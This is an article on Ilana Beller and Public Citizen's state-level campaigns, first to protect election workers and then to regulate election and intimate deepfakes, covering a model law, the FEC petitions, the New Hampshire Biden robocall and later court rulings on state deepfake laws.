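# Ilana Beller and Public Citizen's work on state AI laws

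## Her career before the AI work, and the organization she joined

Ilana Beller leads the work on state artificial intelligence (AI) laws at Public Citizen, a US nonprofit consumer advocacy group. Her title in 2026 is Director of State AI Governance and Technology. She works with state legislators of both parties, and much of that work has been on deepfakes, which are fabricated or altered audio, images or video that realistically show a person saying or doing something they never said or did.

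Beller's background is in organizing. According to Public Citizen's *Ilana Beller*, her staff page in 2026, she began by running large community leadership programs for young people, went on to lead electoral programs for candidates, and holds a master's degree in public administration from New York University. The April 2024 version of the page adds that the young people came from underserved communities, and that her most recent campaign job before Public Citizen was on a presidential candidate's leadership team in Virginia. Tech Policy Press' *Ilana Beller*, a contributor's biography, repeats the details about her electoral work and degree.

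These short professional biographies omit the candidate's name, the election year, the date of the degree and what she did from day to day on the Virginia campaign. No independent source supplies these details.

No public source gives the date Beller joined Public Citizen. She was there by 16 January 2024, when she registered as a lobbyist in Virginia, and may well have started earlier. Her entry in the Virginia Public Access Project's database, *Ilana Beller-Kernish*, lists her as a Field Manager employed by the group and gives her subjects as democracy issues and artificial intelligence. By April 2024 she was Organizing Manager of the Democracy Campaign, the Public Citizen team that works on voting rights, election security and money in politics, and she already led the group's efforts to regulate AI through state legislation. A staff list that Public Citizen published in 2025 still gave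 her that title. So her AI work developed within a team that worked mainly on elections, and it used much of that team's approach.

### Public Citizen

The consumer advocate Ralph Nader founded Public Citizen in 1971 to lobby and campaign for consumer rights, and sat on its board until 1980, according to Wikiwand's *Public Citizen*, a copy of the Wikipedia article on the group. Nader's investigators, known as Nader's Raiders, worked on subjects as varied as nuclear safety, meat processing and pension reform, and the organization still covers a wide range of issues. Its litigation arm, the Litigation Group, dates from 1972, according to *Allison M. Zieve*, Stanford Law School's biography of the group's director. In its review of 2023, Public Citizen (2024) reported the Litigation Group's 66th argument before the US Supreme Court. Other teams cover drug safety, trade, climate and energy, and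 a division called Congress Watch lobbies the federal government. The 2025 staff list places the Democracy Campaign outside Congress Watch, in the president's office with Public Citizen's two co-presidents, Robert Weissman and Lisa Gilbert.

Robert Weissman (2020), the group's president at the time, told Congress in his testimony *Citizens United at 10* that Public Citizen had more than 500,000 members and supporters. By late 2025, *Campaign Coordinator*, a Public Citizen job advertisement, put the figure at more than a million. Both numbers come from the group itself, and "supporters" can be defined loosely. InfluenceWatch's *Public Citizen*, a profile on a conservative watchdog site, reports revenue of about $8.0 million and expenses of about $9.0 million for 2022. Those figures cover Public Citizen, Inc., which has 501(c)(4) status, a US tax category that lets nonprofits lobby without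 the tight limits on charities. They don't include the Public Citizen Foundation, a separate body, so the whole operation is probably bigger.

### The Democracy Campaign and its co-directors

The team's early work centered on *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court ruling that allowed corporations to spend unlimited amounts to influence elections. The campaign was then called Democracy Is For People. For example, Common Dreams (2013) carried an announcement of rallies in more than 75 towns and cities, under a coalition that included the NAACP, Common Cause and MoveOn, with demands about both corporate money and voter suppression.

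Aquene Freechild spoke for the campaign in that announcement as its senior organizer. She had come to Washington in 2011 after organizing with survivors of the chemical disaster in Bhopal, India. By 2015, when Madeline Black profiled her for the group's newsletter in *Get to Know Aquene Freechild*, she was co-director. Her Public Citizen staff page, *Aquene Freechild*, credits her with leading successful campaigns to get Vermont, New Jersey, Illinois, Delaware and Washington to formally call for a constitutional amendment to overturn *Citizens United*. Those campaigns came years before anyone on the team worked on AI. She also co-founded Secure Our Vote, a coalition that presses state and local officials to make voting systems safe from hackers and recoverable after an error.

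The other co-director, Jonah Minkoff-Zern, has a background in protest and mass mobilization. He co-founded a national student organization that helped bring people to the demonstrations against the World Trade Organization in Seattle. Public Citizen's *Jonah Minkoff-Zern* also lists national support for the Florida ballot initiative that restored voting eligibility to people with felony convictions. Minkoff-Zern (2022) recounted in *How the Jan. 6 Hearings Became a Summer Hit* that he and allied groups helped activists plan watch events that year for the congressional hearings on the attack of January 6, 2021, including more than 100 for the first evening. Public Citizen's *Experts*, from April 2026, still lists both co-directors.

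For several years the team's largest effort was federal. In an appeal to donors, Public Citizen (2024) traced it to a 2017 strategy retreat that produced the Declaration for American Democracy, a broad coalition supporting two voting rights bills, the Freedom to Vote Act and the John Lewis Voting Rights Advancement Act. On the first anniversary of the January 6 attack, more than 100 organizations joined in vigils for the bills, and nearly 150 events were scheduled, according to Public Citizen's *Capitol Vigil To Be Held Calling For Lawmakers To Uphold Democracy*. The bills failed in 2022, when supporters fell two votes short of changing the filibuster, the Senate rule that lets a minority block most legislation.

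### Protecting election workers, state by state

State legislatures offered another way to change how elections work. Public Citizen's *Strengthening State Laws to Protect Elections & State Public Officials* explains that states and localities run American elections and that the rules differ from one to the next. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that even for federal elections, every state has its own statutes, constitutional provisions and ballot initiatives. A group can therefore change a good deal without Congress, but it has to work state by state.

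It also has to be quick. Many state legislatures sit for only a few months a year, and Texas's holds a regular session only every other year. A bill that doesn't pass during its session usually has to start again. Governors are a further obstacle. *Elections are Run by the States* (2022), States United Democracy Center's guide to who holds which election powers, notes that governors propose the budgets that pay for election agencies, can send officials to testify on bills, and in some states can strike out single items of spending. In 2023, by its own account, Public Citizen helped persuade Governor Kathy Hochul of New York to veto a bill that would have weakened the state's public financing of campaigns.

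The campaign to protect election workers best shows how the team worked in the states. Threats against these workers rose after the 2020 presidential election. *Protecting Elected Officials from Threats* (Londyn Wiggins, 2023), an article in the group's newsletter, cited an April 2023 Brennan Center study in which nearly one in three election officials reported abuse, threats or harassment because of their jobs. In Arizona, 12 of the 15 county election chiefs had left.

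Public Citizen answered with a model law, which is draft statutory text that an advocacy group offers to legislators to adapt and introduce. For a legislator with a small staff and a short session, such a draft saves weeks of work. For the group, it is a chance to set the terms of the bill before anyone else does. The language that Wiggins described had four parts:

- a ban on harassing and intimidating election workers;
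- limits on doxing, the publication of home addresses and similar private details;
- safeguards against insiders, such as the officials in Mesa County, Colorado, who let someone in to copy the hard drives of voting machines;
- adequate funding for election offices.

Legislatures adopted these parts unevenly. Minnesota covered all four with two laws in 2023, while Oregon's 2022 law deals only with doxing. The insider provisions were adopted least often. At the end of 2023, the group conceded that only a couple of states had passed any, and said it was building "customized campaigns based on the needs in each state."

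The team built coalitions around the draft text. In a 2024 appeal to donors, it described working in 37 states alongside allied organizations. In Alabama, for example, Jalisa Giles, who coordinated the Secure Our Vote campaign, worked closely with state representative Adline Clarke to pass a bill that raised penalties for crimes against election officials, according to another newsletter profile, *Get to Know Jalisa Giles* by Ashlie Alvarez Simms (2024). Governor Kay Ivey, a Republican, signed the bill into law in May 2024. Giles said she spent her workday in strategy meetings, coordinating with partners such as Black Voters Matter and the League of Women Voters, and supporting state organizations with lobbying help, money and materials.

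Some of these methods came from an earlier, foundation-funded project on election security. Democracy Fund Voice's *Election Security and Resiliency* records a grant of $125,000 in 2020 that grew in stages to $1,275,000 and ran to June 2023. The money paid for virtual town halls, petitions, letters to the editor, in-district lobbying and coordinated days of action. Public Citizen also recruited local Republican officials to ask Congress for election funding, an early example of the cross-party approach emphasized in Beller's biographies. The team spent much of its effort stopping bills to expand internet voting, and in its 2025 job advertisement it claimed to have defeated dozens of them.

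The last part of the method was the bill tracker, a public table showing the status of state bills on one subject. Public Citizen's *Tracker* on election officials has a row for every bill, with the state, the bill number, a sentence or two on what it does, and whether the legislature has passed it. Separate tables list enacted laws, protections that already existed, and pending bills, several of which sponsors had to reintroduce after an earlier session ended. Legislators can use the tracker to see what a neighboring state has done, and the press office can use it to get a number to announce.

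In the autumn of 2023, Wiggins counted ten states with new laws protecting election workers, using a list from the Voting Rights Lab, which tracks voting legislation. When Public Citizen launched its own tracker late that year, it counted fifteen states with laws and fifteen more with bills. Part of that increase came from broader counting, since one of the added states was Vermont, whose law dates from 2022. In early 2024, Public Citizen's *Washington Joins Indiana in Enacting Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Election Workers* (2024) put the total at sixteen. By late May, with Alabama and Connecticut, it had reached twenty, according to Public Citizen's *Alabama and Connecticut Join States Enacting Legislation to Protect Election Workers* (2024). The tracker's May 2026 version lists 26 enacted bills in 23 states.

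Other organizations counted fewer states with laws protecting election officials. In *Absentee Voting, Voter Registration, Electoral College Among Year's Top Election Trends* (2023), the National Conference of State Legislatures, which serves legislators of both parties, found four states with such laws in 2023 and seven in the two years before. *Laws Protecting Election Officials Against Threats*, a map from the Movement Advancement Project, a policy research group, shows 19 states and the District of Columbia, while Public Citizen counts 23 states. These two counts differ mostly because they include different kinds of laws. The Movement Advancement Project counts only new laws explicitly meant to protect election officials from the recent threats. Public Citizen also includes a Hawaii law against carrying firearms near polling places and a Washington law that covers candidates and public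 servants in general. Neither choice is unreasonable, but the broader one produces a larger number to publicize.

It is harder to establish how many of these laws Public Citizen brought about. Legislatures had begun to act before its tracker existed. Truthout's *Some States Eye New Protections for Election Workers Ahead of 2024* cites a Voting Rights Lab estimate that 19 states had bills in 2022 and six passed them. Utah State Legislature's *Protection of Election Workers* (2023), a note by the legislature's own researchers, dates the rise in proposals to 2021. The tracker records every law of the relevant kind, regardless of who wrote it or lobbied for it. In 2025, Public Citizen made a more modest claim to job applicants, that it had passed "over a dozen laws" on election officials and voting systems in coalition with others. Alabama is the only state where a named staff member is reported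 to have worked with a named sponsor, and that account comes from the group's own newsletter.

Beller's role in the election-worker campaign is unclear. The press releases quote Giles and the two co-directors, and the tracker lists Freechild and Minkoff-Zern as contacts. Her staff pages mention only that she worked to pass legislation to strengthen and protect democracy. They are much more specific about the other set of state bills the team took up in 2023, on deepfakes in elections, and Public Citizen names her as the person in charge of that work.

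## 2023 and 2024: the campaign for state laws on election deepfakes

On 16 May 2023, Public Citizen (2023) began the campaign by asking the two major parties and their presidential candidates to pledge not to deceive voters with deepfakes or generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. Robert Weissman, the group's president, spoke for it that day and in most of its statements on the subject that year. The group was especially worried about fake videos that spread just before Election Day, when candidates have no time to deny them and voters have no way to check them. No source records a pledge from either party or any candidate.

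In the same announcement, the group called on the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, to ban such material from campaign ads. Federal law already forbids "fraudulent misrepresentation," which includes a candidate pretending to speak for an opponent in a way that damages the opponent. Public Citizen argued that this prohibition covered deceptive deepfakes and that the FEC could therefore write a rule without waiting for Congress.

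The FEC rejected the first petition on a 3–3 vote. The vote split along party lines, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Generated Deepfake Campaign Ads Escape Regulators' Scrutiny*, and Republican commissioner Allen Dickerson argued that the FEC had no jurisdiction and that Public Citizen should go to Congress. In Public Citizen's response, Weissman called the vote "a shocking failure even for a notoriously feckless agency" and said Congress and the states now had to act.

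Public Citizen filed a second petition on 13 July 2023. According to FEC's *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), the group wanted the ban to apply when candidates or their agents use deliberately false AI content to misrepresent opponents, unless the ad clearly discloses that the content is AI-generated and the events never happened. This time the commissioners agreed unanimously to take public comments, according to Inside Political Law's *As States Lead Efforts to Address Deepfakes in Political Ads* (2024), and more than 2,000 arrived. Public Citizen's summary of its own comments, published by Common Dreams (2023), gave two recent examples. Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign had posted fake images of Donald Trump hugging Dr. Anthony Fauci, and someone had cloned the voice of Paul Vallas, a candidate for mayor of Chicago, so that he appeared to condone police brutality.

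The FEC decided the petition on 19 September 2024, less than two months before the election. It voted not to write a rule and instead adopted an interpretive rule, a form of guidance, according to its *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024). It reasoned that the statute is "technology neutral" and covers fraud by AI just as it covers fraud by forged signature. Commissioners Lindenbaum and Broussard wrote in *Statement on Interpretive Rule Regarding 52 U.S.C. § 30124* (2024) that this gave the clarity people had asked for. Weissman had already accused the agency of preparing to "punt on a simple request" in Public Citizen's *FEC's Spineless 'Compromise' Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*. His criticism had merit. The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024) explains that the guidance doesn't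 bind campaigns and leaves open whether a deepfake that shows a candidate saying things they never said counts as misrepresentation, which the petition had asked the FEC to settle.

Even a complete victory at the FEC would have left state and local races untouched, along with deepfakes made by anyone outside a campaign.

### The tracker and the model law

In its review of 2023, Public Citizen (2024) described working with state legislators across the country on bills about deepfakes in election communications. The effort came to cover all 50 states and Washington, D.C., and by June 2026 Public Citizen's tracker of these bills had at least one entry for each.

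Public Citizen launched that tracker on 20 November 2023 (Public Citizen, 2023). It listed five states where such legislation had passed: California, Michigan, Minnesota, Texas and Washington. Bills were pending in Illinois, Kentucky, New Jersey and New York. A later memo by the Montana Legislature lists the same five states as having passed laws from 2019 to 2023. The campaign deserves little credit for most of these laws, because California and Texas first acted in 2019, and Minnesota and Washington enacted theirs in May 2023, the month of the appeal to candidates.

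In the launch announcement, Beller, identified as "democracy campaign field manager," warned that a deepfake could come out "days or hours before an election with no time to debunk it" and change the result. The group had made the same argument in May, and the tracker's introduction repeats it in nearly the same words.

By January 2024 Public Citizen was also promoting a model law, as it had done for election workers. The text defines "synthetic media" as an image, audio recording or video of a person that someone has created or deliberately altered to be realistic but false. It mentions generative adversarial networks, in which one AI network makes fakes and another tries to spot them, but also includes "other digital technology," so conventional editing counts too.

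Synthetic media becomes a "deceptive and fraudulent deepfake" if it depicts a candidate or party and meets an intent test and a reasonable-person test. The intent test requires that someone meant to damage the candidate's or party's reputation "or otherwise deceive a voter." The reasonable-person test can be met in either of two ways:

- a reasonable person would think that a real individual said or did something that never happened;
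- a reasonable person would come away with a fundamentally different impression than the unaltered original would have given.

The second of these matters for real footage that someone has edited, such as a speech slowed down until the speaker sounds drunk.

The prohibition is narrower than the definitions. It applies in the 90 days before an election, to people who distribute a deepfake that they know or should have known is deceptive, and only if the candidate or party is on the state or local ballot. Under the "should have known" standard, a person can violate the prohibition through carelessness.

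The prohibition does not apply to media labeled "This _____ has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence," with "image," "video" or "audio" in the blank. On a video, the label must stay on screen throughout. In an audio message, a speaker must read it clearly at the beginning and the end, and at least every two minutes in longer recordings. Someone who edited a video by hand would have to use the same wording, which wrongly attributes the edit to artificial intelligence.

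Weissman had said in Bloomberg Law's *More States to Push Laws Banning AI Election Deepfakes in 2024* (2023) that the most important thing was to establish that deepfakes are "impermissible in the election context." The model law doesn't quite do that, since it allows any deepfake with a label. But few people would spread a smear labeled as fake, so in practice a disclosure requirement may work much like a ban. People already disagreed about whether labels were enough, and the argument continued into 2025.

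The exemptions mostly protect the press. Broadcasters may show a deepfake in news coverage if they make clear that its authenticity is in question. They may also run a paid ad containing one if they tried in good faith to check it, or if federal law requires them to carry it. News websites, newspapers and magazines may publish a deepfake if they state clearly that it misrepresents the candidate. Satire and parody are exempt altogether.

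The candidate shown in a deepfake can ask a court to stop its publication. The state's election enforcement agency can seek a civil fine of up to $1,000, or up to $5,000 if the distributor intended to cause violence and up to $10,000 for a repeat offense within five years. The text doesn't give voters or political parties a right to sue, even though the definition covers deepfakes of parties.

### The New Hampshire robocall

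On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of residents received a call that used an AI clone of President Biden's voice. It asked them to "save" their vote for November, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024). The Associated Press's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025) reported that Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted orchestrating the message.

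New Hampshire had no election deepfake law at the time. If it had enacted the model law word for word, most of the elements would have been easy to prove. The recording was realistic, false audio, so it was synthetic media. A reasonable listener would have believed that Biden was saying something he never said. Kramer knew what he was sending and sent it well within the law's 90-day window. No official account mentions a label.

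The intent element is slightly harder to meet. Good Morning America's *States are cracking down on deepfakes ahead of the 2024 election* (2024) pointed out that the call was meant to keep voters at home rather than to make Biden look bad, and many of the new state bills didn't clearly cover that. The model law probably does, because a call that gives voters a false instruction from the president is an attempt to "otherwise deceive a voter." Without that phrase, the call probably wouldn't meet the intent element.

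Read literally, the model law would not have covered the call, because it protects a candidate "on the state or local ballot." CBS News reported that Biden had not put his name on the ballot, after a dispute over the primary calendar, and won as a write-in. A prosecutor could still argue that the law applied, because Biden was plainly running for president and the state was counting votes for him.

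In any case, the penalty for a first violation would have been at most $1,000, unless a court treated each call as a separate violation. By contrast, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone calls, imposed a $6 million penalty in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), under a law against disguising the number a call comes from. New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer under existing laws for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. His lawyers argued that Biden wasn't a declared candidate in the primary and that the message never gave his name. In June 2025, a jury acquitted Kramer on all charges.

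The model law also would not apply to a cloned voice of a local election official giving out false information about voting, because the official is neither a candidate nor a party. This was one of six dangerous uses of AI that Josh Lawson, who worked on AI and democracy at the Aspen Institute, and other experts had presented to state election chiefs. None of the six involved an imitation politician. Lawson told Good Morning America that legislators had "perhaps over-calibrated" on fake images of candidates.

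### The 2024 sessions

The call came as many legislatures were starting work. The next day, Public Citizen (2024) and Common Cause petitioned election officials in Alabama, Louisiana and Wisconsin to regulate campaign deepfakes under the states' existing misrepresentation laws. Public Citizen had made the same argument to the FEC. Beller said in the announcement that "democracy itself is at risk" if voters come to believe that misinformation decides elections. No source reports how the officials replied, but the legislatures in all three states passed bills within five months. Wisconsin's became law in March and Alabama's in May. Louisiana's governor vetoed two bills in June.

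Beller registered as a lobbyist in Virginia on 16 January, so she was also lobbying in person or at least preparing to. Neither of the two Virginia bills on the tracker passed that year.

VPAP, the Virginia database, gives Beller's title in her registration as Field Manager. By 7 February, *The race to regulate deepfakes, AI before November*, a Politico newsletter (Culhane, 2024), was calling her "organizing manager for the democracy team." She was probably promoted in the three weeks between the registration and that date, though titles in a lobbying register can easily be out of date. Public Citizen's press releases don't help date the change, because they called her "a democracy advocate" throughout 2024.

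Culhane counted 39 bills in 27 states so far that year, 21 of them proposed in the nearly two weeks since the robocall. The newsletter contains Beller's fullest press comments from this period. Congress was considering a bill to ban deepfakes of federal candidates, but she pointed out that it would not protect state and local candidates. She said people were "very likely" to use deepfakes against them too, so states needed laws whatever Congress did. She added that a federal law would be better for keeping rules consistent across the country, but nobody could assume federal protections would be in place by November.

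Her point about local candidates has some support. Swenson, Merica and Burke (2024), in *'Congress is pathetic'*, described how Adrian Perkins lost his race for reelection as mayor of Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2022. A rival political committee had run a television ad with his face on the body of an actor playing a high school student in trouble with the principal. Perkins, who had little money or staff to answer the ad, thought it was one of many reasons he lost. It's an awkward example for the model law, however, because the ad was satirical and would have been exempt. Perkins also thought the ad hurt him even though it carried a notice disclosing that it used "deep learning computer technology."

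Beller preferred consistent national rules but wanted states to go ahead in the meantime. In the same newsletter, Amazon's general counsel, David Zapolsky, urged Congress to act to avoid "a patchwork of state regulations." This difference became central in the later fight over federal preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law.

State laws accumulated quickly in 2024. This table combines the totals in Public Citizen's announcements with the enactment dates in its tracker.

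| Date | States with laws | New since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2023 | 5 | California, Michigan, Minnesota, Texas, Washington |
| 13 March 2024 | 7 | Indiana, New Mexico |
| Later in March 2024 | 10 | Idaho, Utah, Wisconsin |
| 20 May 2024 | 15 | Alabama, Florida, Mississippi, New York, Oregon |
| October 2024 | 20 | Arizona, Colorado, Delaware, Hawaii, New Hampshire |
| End of 2024 | 21 | Massachusetts, until February 2025 |

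The year ended with 20 states, or 21 counting Massachusetts, whose measure was temporary. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also counted 20 states, 15 of them new in 2024. These totals include quite different laws. Wisconsin requires a disclaimer, while Minnesota prohibits deepfakes made without the candidate's consent and intended to influence an election.

Many more bills failed. Public Citizen counted 40 states with bills in the latest session in *Idaho Becomes 10th State to Regulate AI Deepfakes in Elections* (2024). Bills in Georgia, Kentucky, Maryland, Wyoming and other states passed one chamber and died in the other. Support crossed party lines, and Indiana's House passed its bill unanimously. But some people opposed the bills on free speech grounds, including a Republican legislator in Georgia who said the state's bill "threatens to erode the bedrock of freedom."

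Beller commented on each new milestone. She usually praised the states for acting quickly and across party lines, then told federal officials to follow them. In Public Citizen's *15 States Enact Laws to Regulate AI Deepfakes in Elections* (2024), she called the states' progress "a wake-up call to federal authorities." In October, after the FEC had declined to write a rule, she warned in Public Citizen's *Twenty States Enact Laws to Regulate Political Deepfakes* (2024) that a deepfake could "go viral and sow widespread chaos" before the vote.

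According to her Tech Policy Press biography, the New York Times, CNN, USA Today and the Wall Street Journal have also quoted her. The biography gives no headlines or dates, and the quotes have not been found.

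## 2025: what she told state legislatures

On 6 February 2025, Beller gave the Alaska Senate's State Affairs Committee a 40-minute briefing on deepfakes and chatbots. The committee had no deepfake bill on its calendar that day, so she explained how to write one. The official minutes, Alaska State Legislature's *Senate State Affairs Standing Committee* (2025), are the fullest public record of her arguments. They mostly paraphrase her and spell her first name "Illana", but they reproduce several of her slides word for word.

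### Her examples and figures

Beller described three election deepfakes, including the New Hampshire robocall. In another, from North Carolina, a political action committee circulated a video in which candidate Mark Walker appeared to call himself unqualified and predict that his opponent would win. The video is a less clear case than the robocall because a candidate calling himself unqualified sounds like a joke, and Public Citizen's model law exempts satire.

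Her remaining example was a scandal in Slovakia, which the minutes date to 2024. The well-known Slovak case happened days before the parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, when a fake recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the Progressive Slovakia party, seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The wrong year may be her mistake or the clerk's. The case still supports her point, since the recording came out when there was little time to debunk it.

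Later in the briefing she turned to intimate deepfakes, which show a real person nude or in a sexual act without consent. She said they make up 98 percent of all deepfakes and that 99 percent of the victims are women. Her slides, *A.I. Deepfakes And Chatbots*, give no source for either number. Both match *2023 State of Deepfakes*, a report by Home Security Heroes, a company that reviews identity protection services. That report counted about 95,800 deepfake videos online, and Beller's written testimony in Texas uses nearly the same total. Her claim about all deepfakes goes further than this evidence, because the report's 98 percent is a share of videos and leaves out still images and audio, including the robocall she had just described.

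Her count of 21 states with election deepfake laws was a few days out of date. It apparently included Massachusetts, whose temporary measure ended on 1 February, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019*. She also told the senators that most of the failed bills had run out of time. That explanation is plausible because many sessions are short, but it leaves out the legislators who opposed these bills on free speech grounds and the two bills that Louisiana's governor vetoed.

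### How she would write an election deepfake law

Her advice mostly followed the model law, including its ban on unlabeled deepfakes before an election and its exemptions for satire and news coverage. She emphasized that a law should cover everyone who distributes a deepfake, including candidates, parties, committees and influencers. She also advised protecting people who repost a deepfake without knowing what it is, and platforms that make a reasonable effort to keep deepfakes out. Under "lessons learned," she said that a clear definition is critical and that liability has to fall on the distributor.

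Her summary was more lenient than the model law on one point. She told the senators in a slide that these laws cover only people who "knowingly circulate a deepfake," but the model law also covers people who should have known. A legislator who relied on the briefing would expect careless sharers to be exempt, but the model law might cover them.

The committee's chair, Scott Kawasaki, asked how to tell harmless alterations from those that cross a legal and ethical line. Beller said the key tests in the model law are what the distributor intends and whether a reasonable person would get a fundamentally false impression of what happened. Removing a mole or adjusting a person's height wouldn't be enough. A dispute in Montana the following year involved much harder cases.

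Two days before the Alaska briefing, Beller supported a Vermont bill, S. 23, at a hearing of the Senate Committee on Government Operations. Her slides, *In Support of S. 23*, make many of the same points but add two details that are also in the model law, the 90-day window and the exemption for ads that broadcasters must legally air. Federal law bars stations from censoring candidates' ads, so without this exemption a station could face a state penalty for obeying a federal rule. She later also testified before a House committee, according to the Vermont Legislature's *An act relating to the use of synthetic media in elections* (2025).

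The House passed an amended version in June 2025, and the governor signed the bill on 5 March 2026 (Vermont Legislature, *S.23 (Act 75)*, 2026). The final text's definition is usefully broader than the model law's. It covers a realistic fake of any individual, candidate or not, that attempts to influence an election by giving voters materially false information. That would include the cloned voice of a local election official, which the model law misses, and a fake of a president who isn't on the ballot. For fakes of candidates, the definition depends on whether they injure the candidate's reputation, whereas Beller had advised including the distributor's intent.

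### Labels or bans

Beller told the Alaska senators that a couple of bills were full bans. She recommended a disclosure requirement instead, because it was less likely to face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment.

Some critics thought labels were too weak. Darrell West, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Culhane in February 2024 that disclosure does nothing about the false information itself. He compared it to a bank warning customers that it might defraud them, which "doesn't help with the actual fraud." West preferred Minnesota's outright ban. The former mayor of Shreveport partly blamed his defeat on a labeled ad, which gives West's objection some support.

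Free speech advocates object to bans because they suppress speech, and to mandatory labels because they force speakers to use the government's words. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression says any restriction on expressive uses of AI must limit as little expression as possible.

Another criticism is that states should rely on counterspeech, or answering false speech with true speech. Carver (2024), in *Election Integrity and the First Amendment*, examined the first four state laws and concluded that they made poor use of counterspeech. His main example is a 2019 video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, slowed down to make her seem drunk. It had more than two million views within a day or so, and the *Washington Post* debunked it the day after that. California's news publishers cited the episode as proof that counterspeech works. It also illustrates Beller's worry, because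 a correction that takes two days would come too late for a fake released the day before an election.

### What the courts have decided since

California's AB 2839 prohibited people from knowingly and maliciously distributing materially deceptive election content in the 120 days before an election. Satirists could post deepfakes if they labeled them. Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical political videos, sued the day the governor signed the law in September 2024. Two weeks later, Judge John Mendez blocked most of it in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel." He left in place a disclosure rule for audio, which gave Beller's position some support.

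That support ended in August 2025, when Mendez blocked the law permanently. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in fair elections but found that the law wasn't the least restrictive way to protect it, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025). He also found that the law censored and compelled speech. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case summary by Kohls's lawyers, adds that he found the law too vague and declined to save any part of it. California appealed, and both sides had filed briefs by March 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center had defended the law in a lower-court brief, while the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom (2026) urged the appeals court to uphold the ruling.

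The model law could still survive a similar challenge because it exempts satire without requiring a label. Another California ruling is consistent with Beller's advice to put liability on the distributor. Also in August 2025, Mendez barred the state from enforcing a companion law, AB 2655, against the platforms X and Rumble. That law required platforms to block or label deceptive election content, and he held that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that shields online services from liability for what their users post.

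Vermont's legislators knew about the California decision. Their legislative counsel filed the ruling in *Kohls v. Bonta* (Mendez, 2025) with the papers on S. 23 in January 2026, seven weeks before the governor signed the bill.

The next law, Hawaii's, prohibited people from recklessly distributing deceptive media that risked harming a candidate or changing how people voted, unless the media carried a disclaimer. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) reported that Judge Shanlyn Park held it unconstitutional on 30 January 2026. In *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, Calvert (2026) welcomed the ruling as a victory for satire over an overly broad law. A law that requires only recklessness and a risk of changing votes covers a great deal of ordinary political advertising. Beller had recommended a narrower rule that required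 knowledge and an intent to injure or deceive.

The Montana case is the closest test of her approach. The state's 2025 law, SB 25, applies to AI content that shows a candidate or party with intent to injure their reputation "or otherwise deceive a voter," a phrase also found in Public Citizen's model law. Campaigns may run such content in the 60 days before an election if they label it. The bill's sponsor, state senator Janet Ellis, defended it much as Beller might have, saying "It just requires disclosure" in KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court*.

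Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, and his political committee had sent mailers with AI-generated images. Some showed candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun pins, to symbolize bills they had supported. Another showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a gas pump, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026). Beller's test is easy to apply to the gas pump image, since no reasonable person would think it was real. It is harder to apply to the flag images, because a voter could easily believe that a candidate had posed with a flag, yet the image also makes a point about the candidate's actual voting record. Whether such an image gives a "fundamentally" false impression depends on which of these matters more, which is a political judgment as much as a factual one.

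On 16 September 2026, Judge Susan Watters found that the law likely violates the First Amendment, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Her preliminary order stops the state from enforcing the law only against Bartel and his committee, so they could run their ads in that autumn's legislative races, Lutey (2026) reported in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*.

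Minnesota's outright ban on political deepfakes is still in force. State representative Mary Franson asked for an order blocking it, but a federal appeals court turned her down in February 2026 because she had waited 16 months after the law passed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). X has also challenged the ban. In December 2025, a judge dismissed X's Section 230 claim but didn't address its free speech claim, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

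Judges have ruled against three laws that allowed labeled deepfakes, while Minnesota's ban, the best known, survives. That doesn't show that bans are safer, because Minnesota has won on procedural points such as delay, and neither ruling found the ban constitutional. Beller may still be right that a ban would be harder to defend, since it restricts more speech. But allowing labeled deepfakes has protected laws in court much less than her advice suggested.

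### Intimate deepfakes

Public Citizen also has a model law and a bill tracker for intimate deepfakes. At its launch, the tracker listed 136 proposals in 39 states, and 23 states had enacted laws. Beller said at the time that the problem threatened "everyone from A-list celebrities to middle schoolers." In Alaska, she said that 30 states had laws and that one more bill had just passed.

Beller told the senators that labeling an intimate deepfake as fake should be no defense, because a label does not reduce the psychological harm to the victim or the damage to their reputation. This differs sharply from her advice on elections. An election deepfake does its damage by fooling people, so a label can in principle prevent the damage, but an intimate deepfake humiliates its victim even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake.

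She also explained why adding the word "deepfake" to the definition in an existing law isn't enough. About half the states with laws had written new, standalone ones. Others had added deepfakes to laws against sharing private sexual images, often called revenge porn. Those laws protect privacy, and a court may decide that a fabricated image exposes nothing private, even if it looks exactly like the victim. Beller recommended that the criminal section also require an intent to harass, threaten or alarm, which gives the state a harm to punish other than a breach of privacy. But prosecutors then have to prove intent, and someone who makes such images for money or amusement may not have meant to harass anyone.

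She wanted both civil and criminal remedies because a civil suit can get the victim money and a court order against the image, while the threat of prosecution may deter people from making such images. She would accept consent as a defense, but only if the defendant had more proof than a claim of oral agreement.

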